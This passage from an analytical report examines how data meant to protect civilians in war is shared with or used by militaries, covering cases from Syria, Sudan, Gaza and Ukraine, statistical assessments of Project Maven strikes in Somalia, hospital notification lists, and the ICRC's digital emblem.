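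There is no good evidence of hostile use, in which the military would have used the map to find and attack civilians. The strikes CNN verified in areas where people had been sent are consistent with hostile use, but also with attacks on fighters there, errors, or indifference to the warnings. Non-delivery does not fit well either, because the units that carried out strikes had access to the map. That access solved the problem seen at Minab, but it also spread the map's errors to everyone who relied on it.

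The military could have kept much of the protection with less of that risk by letting a red block stop or delay a strike but disregarding a green one until somebody had looked at the building. Flat phone batteries would still have hidden some crowded blocks, but a missing signal would no longer have served as evidence that a house was nearly empty. The military would have had to accept fewer strikes or assign more people and drones to checking buildings. According to Abraham's sources, it had chosen the automated estimate to avoid the delay of such checks.

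## Warning networks, monitoring drones and aid sites with military users

The Israeli military built its own population map, so it did not need to get the results from anyone else. Charities, companies and universities have built other systems to warn, monitor or feed civilians, and armies have gained access to some of them. Access is usually easier to document than use, because a photograph can show an officer in front of a screen, but only an army's own records can show that a strike followed.

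### Air-raid warnings in Syria and a government app in Ukraine

The White Helmets, volunteer rescuers in opposition-held Syria, used to pass on warnings by walkie-talkie and switch on sirens by hand. This was slow and reached few people, according to Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (2023). In 2016 the technology company Hala Systems began developing Sentry, which automated the warnings.

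Loveluck (2018), in *The Secret App that Gives Syrian Civilians Minutes to Escape Airstrikes*, describes how Hala's warning system, Sentry, worked. A spotter in the hills near a Syrian military airport saw a warplane gather speed on the runway and sent the details by phone to a server abroad. Software there predicted the aircraft's likely target, and Hala sent warnings over social media. Sentry raised an alarm only after several credible reports. Alerts also went out on local radio and through sirens that Hala set off remotely, and residents had eight minutes on average to find shelter, according to Arab News' *Air raid warning tech gives Syrians life-saving minutes*.

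Hala always meant the data for more than warnings. Its own description, in MIT Solve's *Hala Systems*, also lists documenting war crimes, coordinating emergency services and monitoring ceasefires. None of these is a military use, but the spotters were still in danger, because to Syrian air force officers a person who reports take-offs from a military airport looks much like a rebel scout.

Anyone could receive the alerts, so fighters could take cover too. There appears to be no published evidence of a more serious military use, such as rebel crews using Sentry's data to aim at aircraft. The data was poorly suited to aiming, because a spotter's report of a take-off does not give a gunner the jet's later position or height, and a jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 100 kilometres in eight minutes. An alert could still help a crew with a shoulder-fired missile, because the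 crew would know when to go outside and look up.

Sentry is therefore the best candidate for a system whose protective and military uses stayed separate, but proving that they did would be very difficult. A fighter who heard a public siren and carried a missile onto a roof would have left no trace in Hala's files. The company's server logs could show who opened the spotters' raw reports, but not what those people told others. Comparing aircraft losses in areas with and without Sentry wouldn't help much either, because rebels shot down so few jets that any difference could be due to chance.

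Hala's funders may also have influenced which aircraft Sentry warned about. In 2018 they were Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Denmark, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. All four belonged to the US-led coalition against Islamic State, and Sentry gave no warnings of coalition aircraft, which had also killed civilians. AFP attributes this to Sentry's need for people on the ground to watch the sky and install sensors, which limited where it could operate. That is plausible, because recruiting spotters in Islamic State territory would have been extremely dangerous. But the funders also had an obvious interest in nobody announcing their own bombers. Either could explain the gap, and only Hala's internal planning could show which is right. If the funders did influence coverage, they would have left some civilians unwarned without misusing any data.

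The Ukrainian government, which commands the army, also runs Diia, a civilian app that connects people to public services. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, report that the government has also used Diia to draw on the population for "wartime situational awareness". They mention this only as an example and do not trace what the army did with any user's report, so it is good evidence that the app served a military purpose, but not that it contributed to particular strikes.

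Trusilo and Danks argue that developers bear some responsibility for any use of their technology in a conflict if they could reasonably have foreseen that use, even if they did not intend it. They say developers can reduce this responsibility by taking steps to make such uses less likely. This makes sense for a feature that a company could remove or restrict. It is harder to apply to Sentry, because Hala could easily foresee that fighters would hear the sirens but could prevent it only by leaving civilians without a warning.

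### Satellite pictures of Sudan

The Satellite Sentinel Project, backed by the actor George Clooney, published its information for anyone to see. Its analysts at Harvard studied commercial satellite images of Sudan from December 2010 to June 2012, as the south prepared to secede and then did. Both sides claimed the border regions of Abyei, Blue Nile and South Kordofan, and observers expected violence there.

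The project looked for civilians in danger and for the forces that might attack them. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's report on this pilot phase, *Making the World a Witness*, covers displaced people at a UN compound in Kadugli, possible mass graves in the same town, and an apparent battalion-sized formation of Sudanese army vehicles near Al Damazin. Another project report showed army checkpoints near Kadugli and north of Abyei, according to the notes to the podcast episode *Grave Oversight*.

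The pictures could deter an attack or alert the outside world only if many people saw them, so the project could not restrict access without giving up its purpose. A rebel commander could read the reports as easily as a diplomat. The danger was probably different for vehicle columns and checkpoints, because a column may be gone the next day while a checkpoint with barriers can stay in place for weeks. Delaying publication by a week would have made the picture of the column nearly useless to both an attacker and a village in its path, but the picture of the checkpoint would still have helped an attacker.

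Readers of a public report leave no record of what they do with it. If rebels attacked a checkpoint after the report published a picture of it, they might have learned about the checkpoint from the report or from anyone who had driven past. An investigator would need the rebels' messages or a participant's testimony to tell which.

Nathaniel Raymond, who helped develop the project's methods, has since accepted criticism that South Sudan should not have been a testing ground for humanitarian experiments. He said the project had always been an experiment, which was itself a problem, but asked whether the alternative was to do nothing. Raymond thus admitted that the staff tried an unproven method on people who had not agreed to it, but his admission is not evidence that a particular picture led to a particular attack.

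Raymond later worked on Sudan again with the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University. In 2023, with US State Department funding, the lab published pictures of burned villages in Darfur, according to Sudan War Monitor's *American-funded conflict monitors release report with satellite photos*. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) claimed full control of the Darfur city of El-Fasher on 26 October 2025. Two days later the lab published satellite pictures of unexplained white objects at the city's maternity hospital. Raymond told AFP, in a report carried by Seed Daily, that such pictures were the only way to monitor events there. Where that is true, ending publication would leave the public unable to monitor events.

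Yale Humanitarian Research Lab's *Military Assistance to RSF Occurring at ENDF Base in Asosa, Ethiopia* (April 2026) names a working military site in its title. The ENDF is the Ethiopian army. Sudan's army, which is fighting the RSF, has an obvious interest in the base. The lab used commercial satellite images, and an army could probably buy similar ones. The lab's report adds where to look, which is useful both to diplomats trying to stop the assistance and to anyone who wants to bomb the base. The lab could have named only the country, but then Ethiopia could have denied the accusation much more easily.

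A charity's map of armed groups can resemble a target file even more closely. After the Syrian civil war began, the Carter Center, an American peace charity, collected the names, locations and weapons of rebel groups from their YouTube videos. Its staff and Palantir entered data from at least 3,000 videos into Palantir's Gotham software (Fortune, 2016). Armies also use Gotham, but that doesn't show that any army saw the Carter Center's records. Evidence about Palantir in Gaza calls for the same caution.

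### Cameras at Gaza's food sites

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), an American organisation backed by Israel, opened its first food distribution site in Gaza on 26 May 2025. In its plan, GHF promised aid "based solely on need", with no eligibility requirements. Global Voices' *A new aid regime for Gaza* (2025) says that GHF also planned to coordinate all movements with the Israeli army and that, according to press reports, soldiers were already expected to screen people with facial recognition. Israeli forces and private contractors put the distribution system in place, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israeli Killings of Palestinians Seeking Food a War Crime* (2025). The army therefore already knew where the food was, but the sites could give it information about the people who came for it.

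Two American security contractors said in Associated Press' *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025) that cameras filmed each aid distribution, and that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage live in a shipping container on the Israeli side of the Kerem Shalom crossing. One of them said some cameras had facial recognition software, which displayed a person's name and age if the system already held their details. Soldiers took notes and compared the information with their own drone footage. The same contractor said Safe Reach Solutions (SRS), which ran the sites, told staff to photograph anyone who looked "out of place", and that these photographs went into the database.

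Both contractors described the shared control room, but only one described facial recognition. The Associated Press saw video streams labelled "analytics", which that contractor said used facial recognition, but the label would also fit software that counts people in a crowd. The strongest evidence is an internal SRS report from June 2025 that the news agency saw. According to the report, the company's intelligence team would circulate a card with photographs of "persons of interest" taken at the sites. Reporters could not visit the sites or verify the contractors' accounts.

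SRS said it had never used biometrics and that accusations of intelligence gathering were false. The second denial is hard to reconcile with the card, unless the company means that it used the photographs only to protect its own guards. Shomrim's *New Details Emerge About the U.S. Security Firm* reports that SRS had also recruited former intelligence staff to analyse pictures from satellites, drones and cameras. An Israeli security official said there were no security screening systems "developed or operated by the army within the aid sites". This could be true even if both contractors were right, because they said a private company ran the cameras and the soldiers watched from outside.

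If the software did display names, someone must have supplied a collection of identified faces. The contractor did not know where it came from, but the Israeli military had a very large one. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a November 2026 investigation by The Guardian. Citing leaked documents, The Guardian reported that the military sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for facial recognition in the first months of the war, and that soldiers routinely photographed displaced people at checkpoints. This makes the contractor's claim more plausible, but the summary does not connect the photographs with the food sites.

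Facial recognition also makes mistakes. According to West Point's Lieber Institute, whistleblowers said systems in Gaza had wrongly identified civilians as wanted militants, which led to arrests and interrogations. Large crowds make this worse. Suppose 5,000 people pass the cameras in a day and 20 are on a wanted list. If the software recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.5% of the others, it will produce 18 correct alerts and about 25 false ones. If only two of the 5,000 are wanted, false alerts will outnumber correct ones by about 14 to one.

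There is no public evidence that a strike or arrest resulted from a picture taken at a food site. *The Cost of Aid* (2025), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, discusses the consequences "if" the sites' data feeds into targeting. Gaza's Health Ministry and witnesses said that several hundred people had died by early July 2025 in shootings near the sites, mostly on the roads leading to them. The military said its troops fired only warning shots. These deaths show how dangerous it was to collect food, but they are not evidence that facial recognition was used for targeting, because soldiers can fire at a crowd without it.

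Arrest files would be better evidence. If soldiers repeatedly detained people within hours of their visits to a site, and the files contained photographs taken there, the military had almost certainly used the cameras to find them. The evidence for this would be much weaker if the files contained only checkpoint photographs.

People who came for food could hardly refuse the cameras, because Israel had blocked all food from entering Gaza for two and a half months before GHF opened. A promise of aid without eligibility requirements is worth much less if the army may identify people when they collect the food.

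### Convoys and drones at the US coordination centre

In October 2025, after the ceasefire, CENTCOM opened a Civil-Military Coordination Center in the Israeli town of Kiryat Gat. CENTCOM (2025) said the centre would help humanitarian, logistical and security assistance flow into Gaza. It was never purely an aid office, so military involvement there does not prove that anyone repurposed aid data. By December, about 60 countries and organisations had representatives at the centre, and staff could monitor events in Gaza in real time, according to CENTCOM's *CMCC Achieves Gaza Support Milestone, Welcomes More Partners* (2025).

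*In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy*, a +972 Magazine report reprinted by Responsible Statecraft, cites a seating chart for a CENTCOM office that listed a "Maven Field Service Representative". The report infers that Maven would help American and Israeli forces conduct surveillance and choose whom to detain or kill. The chart is weak evidence for this because Maven has spread across the US regional commands and into logistics, so a CENTCOM office would probably have a Maven specialist even if it handled only logistics.

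Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said that Palantir had a permanent desk at the centre. Its representative sat in the operations room, where staff used drones to follow aid convoys and distributions and entered data about them into Palantir's systems. A press photograph from November 2025 shows Gaia, a Palantir map program, on a screen there. Palantir did not answer the outlet's questions.

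A Palantir feature can make data in Foundry, its civilian platform, available in Gotham, which armies use for targeting. Drop Site News says that convoy routes could "in theory" pass from Foundry to Gotham this way, but that nobody has established whether the centre uses either product for aid. Because of this feature, using different software for aid and targeting would do little to stop someone who wanted to share the data, but the feature is not evidence that anyone has done so.

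Israel would probably have learned little from the routes alone, because it controlled the crossings into Gaza and already required aid organisations to coordinate many of their journeys. Information from further along the route would be more useful, such as how much food reached a particular camp, which local group guarded it and who collected it. Drone footage of a distribution would show some of this. The footage could also protect a convoy if the people watching it warned Israeli forces that the trucks carried food. The World Central Kitchen convoy needed such a warning in 2024.

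The centre kept some people apart by floor. Israel Today's *The 'unprecedented' US-Israeli coordination center for Gaza* describes floors for Americans only, floors for people from many countries, and a floor for Israeli officials, including the army and the intelligence agencies Mossad and Shin Bet. But people on different floors can still use the same database. To know how far the separation went, an outsider would need a list of user accounts and what each could open.

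Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (2026) reports that Palantir also supplied the platform for a joint US-Israeli military intelligence centre in Kiryat Gat, where staff from the contractor Barbaricum operated it. It is unclear whether this centre was part of the coordination centre or a separate operation nearby. If it was part of the coordination centre, aid monitoring and intelligence work were using the same supplier in the same place. The shared supplier would matter less if the two were separate, since Palantir sells to many customers who do not see each other's data.

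American officers monitored Israeli troops in real time during the ceasefire, yet Israeli soldiers killed more than 340 Palestinians in about its first six weeks, according to Gaza's Health Ministry. Diplomats said the centre lacked the authority to enforce the truce or ensure that aid arrived, according to *US to 'close' its flagship Gaza mission as Trump plan stalls* (2026), a Reuters story in Gulf Today. The centre may therefore have carried the risk of military access while providing rather little protection.

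The remaining separation between aid and security may also be shrinking. The same diplomats said the centre would close and hand its aid and monitoring work to a US-commanded security force for Gaza. The Board of Peace, which President Trump set up to oversee Gaza policy, called the report "wrong", according to The Jerusalem Post. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still expected the centre to continue under a new name, the International Gaza Support Center. Whatever the centre is called, the aid monitors will find it harder to refuse a request for their data if one general commands both them and the soldiers.

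### What the systems with military users had in common

Four conditions may explain why armies gained access: the same people operated the protective and military sides, the data was live, there was a single funder, and a warring party had power over access. The systems differ considerably in how many they met.

| System | Shared operators | Live data | Funding | Party with power over access | Military use |
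|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, Syria | None known | Yes | Four allied governments | None over the alerts | Fighters could hear alerts; nothing further shown |
| Diia, Ukraine | Yes, one government | Probably | Ukrainian government | Ukrainian government | Wartime awareness; details unclear |
| Satellite Sentinel, Sudan | None known | No, published reports | Clooney and other private backers | None | Open to anyone; hard to trace |
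| GHF food sites, Gaza | Yes, according to two contractors | Yes | US government and undisclosed sources | Israel | Soldiers reportedly watched and took notes |
| Coordination centre, Kiryat Gat | Yes | Yes | Mainly the US government | Israel | Access likely; use in strikes not shown |

Shared operators seem to matter most for access. If soldiers and aid analysts share a screen, nobody has to request a file or approve its transfer, and there may be no record that information was shared. Contractors can also carry working habits and contacts from one project to the next. The coordination centre occupies GHF's former headquarters, and Drop Site News reports that SRS staff took over seats there that had been reserved for UN agencies. This doesn't show that SRS brought any photographs with it, but renaming the site would not have prevented it from doing so.

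Live data is more useful than older data against people who move. The two Gaza systems had live data, but so did Sentry, and no comparable military use of Sentry is known. The difference is probably that Sentry's spotters reported aircraft, whereas the food-site cameras recorded the faces of people on the ground. A live feed that identifies individuals is much more dangerous to them than a feed of aircraft takeoffs.

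The evidence for the single-funder condition is weaker. Sentry had four funders, but they were allies in the same war, so having four gave it little independence. The State Department funded Yale's early monitoring of the current war in Sudan, but the main military risk came from publishing the work, not from the funder's access to it. It is probably more useful to ask whether a funder or its ally is fighting where the system operates. In Gaza, the United States funded GHF and ran the coordination centre while supporting Israel militarily.

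Power over access may explain some of the other conditions. Israel controlled the crossings and the zones where GHF's sites stood, and it planned to ban dozens of aid groups from March 2026 under its rules on employees' details. A government in that position can insist on a shared control room or a live feed, and an organisation that refuses may have to stop delivering food. Where this happens, the shared operators and live data result from Israel's power over access and are not separate causes.

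These cases are too few and too similar to rank the conditions with much confidence. The two Gaza systems involved the same army, the same building and a shared contractor, so they hardly count as independent examples. Journalists also investigated them on suspicion of military use, and a system with all four conditions and no misuse would probably never have made the news.

Military use of information does not always betray the people who supply it. A Ukrainian who knowingly reports on Russian forces through Diia presumably wants the army to act on the report, although reporting can put that person at risk. A parent who walks to a food site in Gaza, however, has not agreed to military use of information collected there.

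## What counts and statistical comparisons show

Investigators and journalists chose most of the cases so far because something had gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often protective information works. Counts of many strikes could show this if they compared similar strikes with and without that information. For military AI, the closest thing to such a test is a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived.

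### Somalia before and after Maven

Katrina Manson found that Maven reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), compares the alleged US strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the version of the analysis in The Intercept and gives the counts, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

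| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the numbers. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is also accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Maven caused the rise, which the article doesn't claim and the data could not support.

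Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for only 19. A single strike that killed 20 people could account for all 19, so the rise in deaths per strike is weak evidence of a change. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is not much more reliable. If the fractions stand for about 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

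The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. But the looser rules came nine months before Maven, so they already covered more than a third of the "before" period. This would have made the difference between the two periods smaller than in a clean comparison of strict and loose rules. An analyst with monthly counts could compare those nine months with the two years that followed, which would hold this one rule constant.

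Later strike totals also suggest that policy affects the pace of bombing more than software does. Common Dreams cites counts of 48 US strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone, and 51 during Joe Biden's four years, when the military was extending Maven. After Trump loosened the rules again, the total reached 124 in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). Maven may have helped the military find enough targets to sustain that many strikes, but it evidently didn't determine how many there were.

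Another problem is that the data collectors changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the change came about halfway through the "after" period. Airwars also widened its focus to include ground operations, as The Intercept (2020) reported. If the newer team searched harder, it would have found more strikes and deaths even if nothing had changed on the ground.

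The United States never acknowledged many of the strikes. *Appendix A* (2023), Airwars data compiled for a paper on the air campaign, counts 329 likely US airstrikes, of which US Africa Command claimed 245. An unacknowledged strike usually enters the records because somebody nearby reported it, and people are probably more likely to report a strike that killed someone. According to an article reposted by Hiiraan Online, Airwars' broad criteria also risk crediting other forces' strikes to the United States. The criteria are defensible because narrower ones would leave out covert strikes, but they make a rate of harm per strike hard to interpret.

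The totals are also hard to reconcile. Airwars' own page on Somalia gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007, while the two periods in Shabibi's comparison add up to at least 104 deaths in only four years. The comparison presumably includes weaker claims, since it covers all alleged strikes. Those claims would distort the result only if their share differed between the two periods.

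None of this shows that Maven was harmless. If looser rules raised deaths per strike by 65% and Maven lowered them by 20%, the combined effect would be the 32% rise seen in the counts. The same rise could also occur if the rules had a smaller effect and Maven made strikes deadlier. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need data from a country whose military loosened its rules at the same time but did not use Maven.

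It is also unclear how much anybody used Maven in its first months, because analysts in the Somalia trial switched it off until engineers had adjusted it. Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, but that figure is not specific to Somalia. Military Times cited later Pentagon data that put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure how often objects were identified correctly, not how many civilians died. Because Maven was used to find targets in Somalia, the comparison tests the claim that better targeting software spares civilians. It provides little evidence about software that looks for civilians in order to stop a strike.

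Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply contains no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

### Which strikes used AI

Comparing individual strikes would be much better than comparing two periods, but it requires knowing which strikes used AI. According to Shabibi, the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified. The military itself may not always know which strikes used AI.

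In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI anywhere in the targeting process, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was among those Moore had described.

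That seems to contradict the people who told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data so investigators can trace it. Perhaps the tags did not exist in 2024, or nobody connected them to the strike file, or the spokesperson had no access to them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. A label on an image helps a researcher only if the record of the strike also includes that label.

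Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of reported civilian harm and found that they had not examined the technology behind the choice of target. Counts based on these assessments can therefore miss the use of AI. In 2019, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, so until then any outside researcher would have counted the attack among those with no known use of AI.

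Such errors usually hide real differences. Suppose strikes with AI harm civilians 10% of the time and strikes without it 20% of the time, with equal numbers of each. If 30% of each kind are recorded in the wrong group, the measured rates will be 13% and 17%. AI would have halved the risk, but the study would show a much smaller benefit, and with a few hundred strikes it might detect no difference. If AI doubled the risk, the same errors would hide most of the increase.

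Even with better records, an analyst would have to compare strikes with similar targets, surroundings and urgency, because officers may use AI for the most hurried strikes or in the most crowded places. In a recent war, there may be no similar strikes made without AI to compare. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). A researcher could still examine which of Maven's functions the staff used and whether a warning about civilians appeared, but would need the military's logs.

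US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm with the public in 2025, DeCamp notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Repeating the Somalia comparison for 2025 and 2026 would therefore involve many more strikes, with less official information about each.

### Two thousand incidents and what AI might have changed

CNA analyzed individual incidents rather than comparing time periods, and had access to operational records that outsiders lack. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. The method came from friendly-fire research, in which analysts reconstructed each event to find where the mistake arose.

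In about half of the incidents in Afghanistan in which civilians died, the attackers had mistaken civilians for the target, which CNA calls misidentification. Commanders there had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target, which CNA calls collateral damage. A more precise bomb can help only with collateral damage.

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* divides the two causes into twelve pathways and says AI could at least partly reduce the harm from all of them. It proposes four functions as starting points. The pathways fall into five broader types, which the four functions cover unevenly.

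| Cause | How it happens | Most relevant of the four functions |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Civilians look or behave like a threat | Recognising a red cross or other protected symbol |
| Misidentification | A drone crew loses a fighter's car and follows a family's car instead | Warning that the tracked vehicle has changed |
| Collateral damage | The planner expects the harm and accepts it | None |
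| Collateral damage | Nobody notices civilians who are inside or who arrive late | Warning of new arrivals, or of changes since the damage estimate |
| Collateral damage | The bomb misses or sets off other explosions | None |

The first row is the weakest match. A family in an unmarked car has no symbol for software to recognise, and misreading civilians' behaviour was a large part of the problem at checkpoints. CNA suggests that software could also model ordinary civilian routines. This might help more, but it is far harder than finding a red cross on a roof.

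CNA applied its ideas to the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, in which the crew mistook an aid worker's car for a suicide bomber's. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that an alert about people entering the area could have triggered a pause, and that a map of aid offices could have explained one of the driver's stops. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody ran the software on the Kabul footage, and choosing the right alert is much easier after learning what went wrong.

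CNA's collection can show where AI could help, but not that it does. It contains only strikes that harmed civilians, so it cannot show how often the same warning signs appeared before strikes that harmed nobody. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikes would harm civilians. An alert that sounds before 80% of those would catch 40. If it also sounds before 30% of the other 950, it will produce 285 false alarms, about seven for every correct one. Staff may then start ignoring the alerts. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, recounts how Uber turned down the safety settings on its self-driving test cars because the alerts distracted drivers, and one of the cars later killed a pedestrian.

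A precaution that sounds sensible can increase harm to civilians. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. CNA found that this increased the harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people before firing at them.

There is better evidence that CNA's analysis itself helped. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their guidance in response to it, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and the rate per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. This is another before-and-after comparison, and CNA was assessing the results of its own advice, so some of the doubts about the Somalia figures apply here too. Lewis and Ilachinski note that the rate depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. In any case, the improvement came from people studying incidents and changing the rules, with no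 AI involved.

The closest thing to a trial of the four functions is a set of Australian field experiments on recognising protected symbols. CNA says the experiments showed that the idea was useful, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. An army could measure these rates cheaply by running the software on stored video from past strikes, including strikes that harmed no civilians, without telling the people who score the alerts how each strike ended. To learn whether crews would act on the alerts, it could switch them on for some units chosen at random. It should then count total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike, to detect any clearance effect.

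### Hospitals that notified and hospitals that did not

Notification is easier to study than AI in one respect, because aid organisations know which hospitals joined and when. The New York Times found that 27 of the 182 sites on the Syrian list, or 15%, had been damaged. But that figure means little without a rate for similar unlisted sites, which the main investigations do not give.

Even with both rates, the comparison could be misleading. Suppose attackers hit 60 of 200 notified hospitals (30%) and 40 of 200 others (20%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Notification might have raised the risk by half, or the hospitals in most danger might have been the ones that chose to notify, as in this invented breakdown.

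| Location | Notified hospitals hit | Other hospitals hit |
|---|---|---|
| Near the front | 48 of 120 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Elsewhere | 12 of 80 (15%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

In this case, notification makes no difference in either place. Notified hospitals are hit more often overall only because more of them are near the front. The same totals could also occur if notification helped. For example, attackers could have hit 56 of 160 notified hospitals near the front (35%) and 18 of 40 others there (45%), along with 4 of 40 notified hospitals elsewhere (10%) and 22 of 160 others (about 14%).

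A proper study would start with a register of every health facility in the area, including those that were not attacked. For each month it would record each facility's type, size, distance to the front and earlier attacks, whether it had given notice of its location, and which armies had received the coordinates. Analysts could then compare similar hospitals on and off the notification list in the same month. People who did not know which hospitals were on the list should decide what counts as an attack. Otherwise a charity that joined the list to collect evidence might report minor damage such as broken windows, while an unlisted clinic reported only direct hits.

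Matching would still miss dangers that the staff knew about but the researcher did not, such as a threat from a local commander. Donors to hospitals in Syria may have provided a way around this problem, since many required hospitals to join the system to receive support. If a donor imposed that rule on all its hospitals on the same day, those hospitals joined because of the rule and not because they expected an attack. Researchers could compare them with the hospitals of a donor that had no such rule, provided the two groups had faced similar attack rates beforehand.

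A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, but it is hard to see who would agree to one. OCHA could perhaps send a backlog of forms in random order, since some hospitals would have to wait anyway. But if attackers hit 2% of hospitals a month, and 100 hospitals joined a month before another 100, each group would have about two attacks on average in that month, far too few for a useful comparison.

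OCHA would have to keep the register confidential, because a file listing every clinic with its distance from the front would be more useful to an attacker than the notifications. OCHA's own analysts could run the comparison and publish only the rates. The result would apply mainly to the army studied. Even if notification made no difference in Idlib, where the attackers probably already knew most of the locations, it might still save lives with an army that bombs hospitals by mistake.

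## Technical, contractual and institutional limits on reuse

An aid organisation usually has to decide whether to share a location with an army without knowing whether sharing it makes an attack more likely. The decision would be easier if the organisation could limit how the army uses the location. Engineers, lawyers and officials have proposed several ways to do this, but hardly anyone has tested them in a war.

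### A digital red cross

A red cross on a hospital's roof may stop a pilot from attacking, but it cannot mark the hospital's computers. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem for them since 2020. After nearly four years of consultations, it settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes a digital emblem for protected services. A hospital signs a short digital statement, with start and end dates, that a particular internet address belongs to a protected service. An authority such as a government signs a second statement vouching for the hospital. Before attacking that address, a military hacker collects both statements and checks the signatures. The emblem marks internet addresses rather than physical locations, so it does not help a planner decide where to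 drop a bomb.

Attackers will not check for protection if checking gives away the attack, a problem that affects site lists and that the digital emblem's designers also faced. The paper that introduced the design, *ADEM* (2023), calls for "covert inspection", meaning that nobody can tell who has looked at an emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, who work on the project at the ICRC, point out that a painted red cross already has this property. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is drafting requirements for digital emblems. In the current draft, *Digital Emblems*, Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) warn that without covert inspection, defenders could use emblems to detect intruders.

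The emblem mainly addresses non-delivery, because attackers find it at the target and do not depend on anyone passing them a list. It does not prevent hostile use. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that displaying an emblem can make an attack more likely, so they want hospitals to be able to remove it without anyone being able to tell afterwards that it was ever there. This would avoid the leak that occurs when a charity takes a warehouse off a notification list, but an army that copied the emblem before its removal would still have the copy. ADEM also requires organisations to register their main keys in public logs that nobody can edit unnoticed, so an outsider could still learn that a charity had once prepared to use emblems, though not on which computers.

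Secret checking also makes it harder to hold attackers to account. Fainchtein and colleagues describe three levels of proof after an attack: that the emblem was available, that the attacker fetched it, and that the attacker verified it. A hospital that could prove either of the last two would know who had checked, so secret checking leaves it able to prove only the first. The UN Board of Inquiry lacked similar evidence in Syria, where it knew that OCHA had sent coordinates to Russia but not whether the Syrian air force saw them. An attacker could keep a record of its checks, but would presumably release it only when it helped the attacker's case.

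*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that governments could also cheat by giving a military computer the internet address of a protected one, or by routing military traffic through a hospital's machine. The paper instead proposes tying the emblem to a secure part of the protected computer's chip. Attackers first break into the computer and then receive proof of its protected status over a connection that looks like any other. A prototype added about 144 milliseconds per connection, which is fast enough. But the method works only if the attacker is already inside the hospital's computer, and nothing comparable exists for an air strike.

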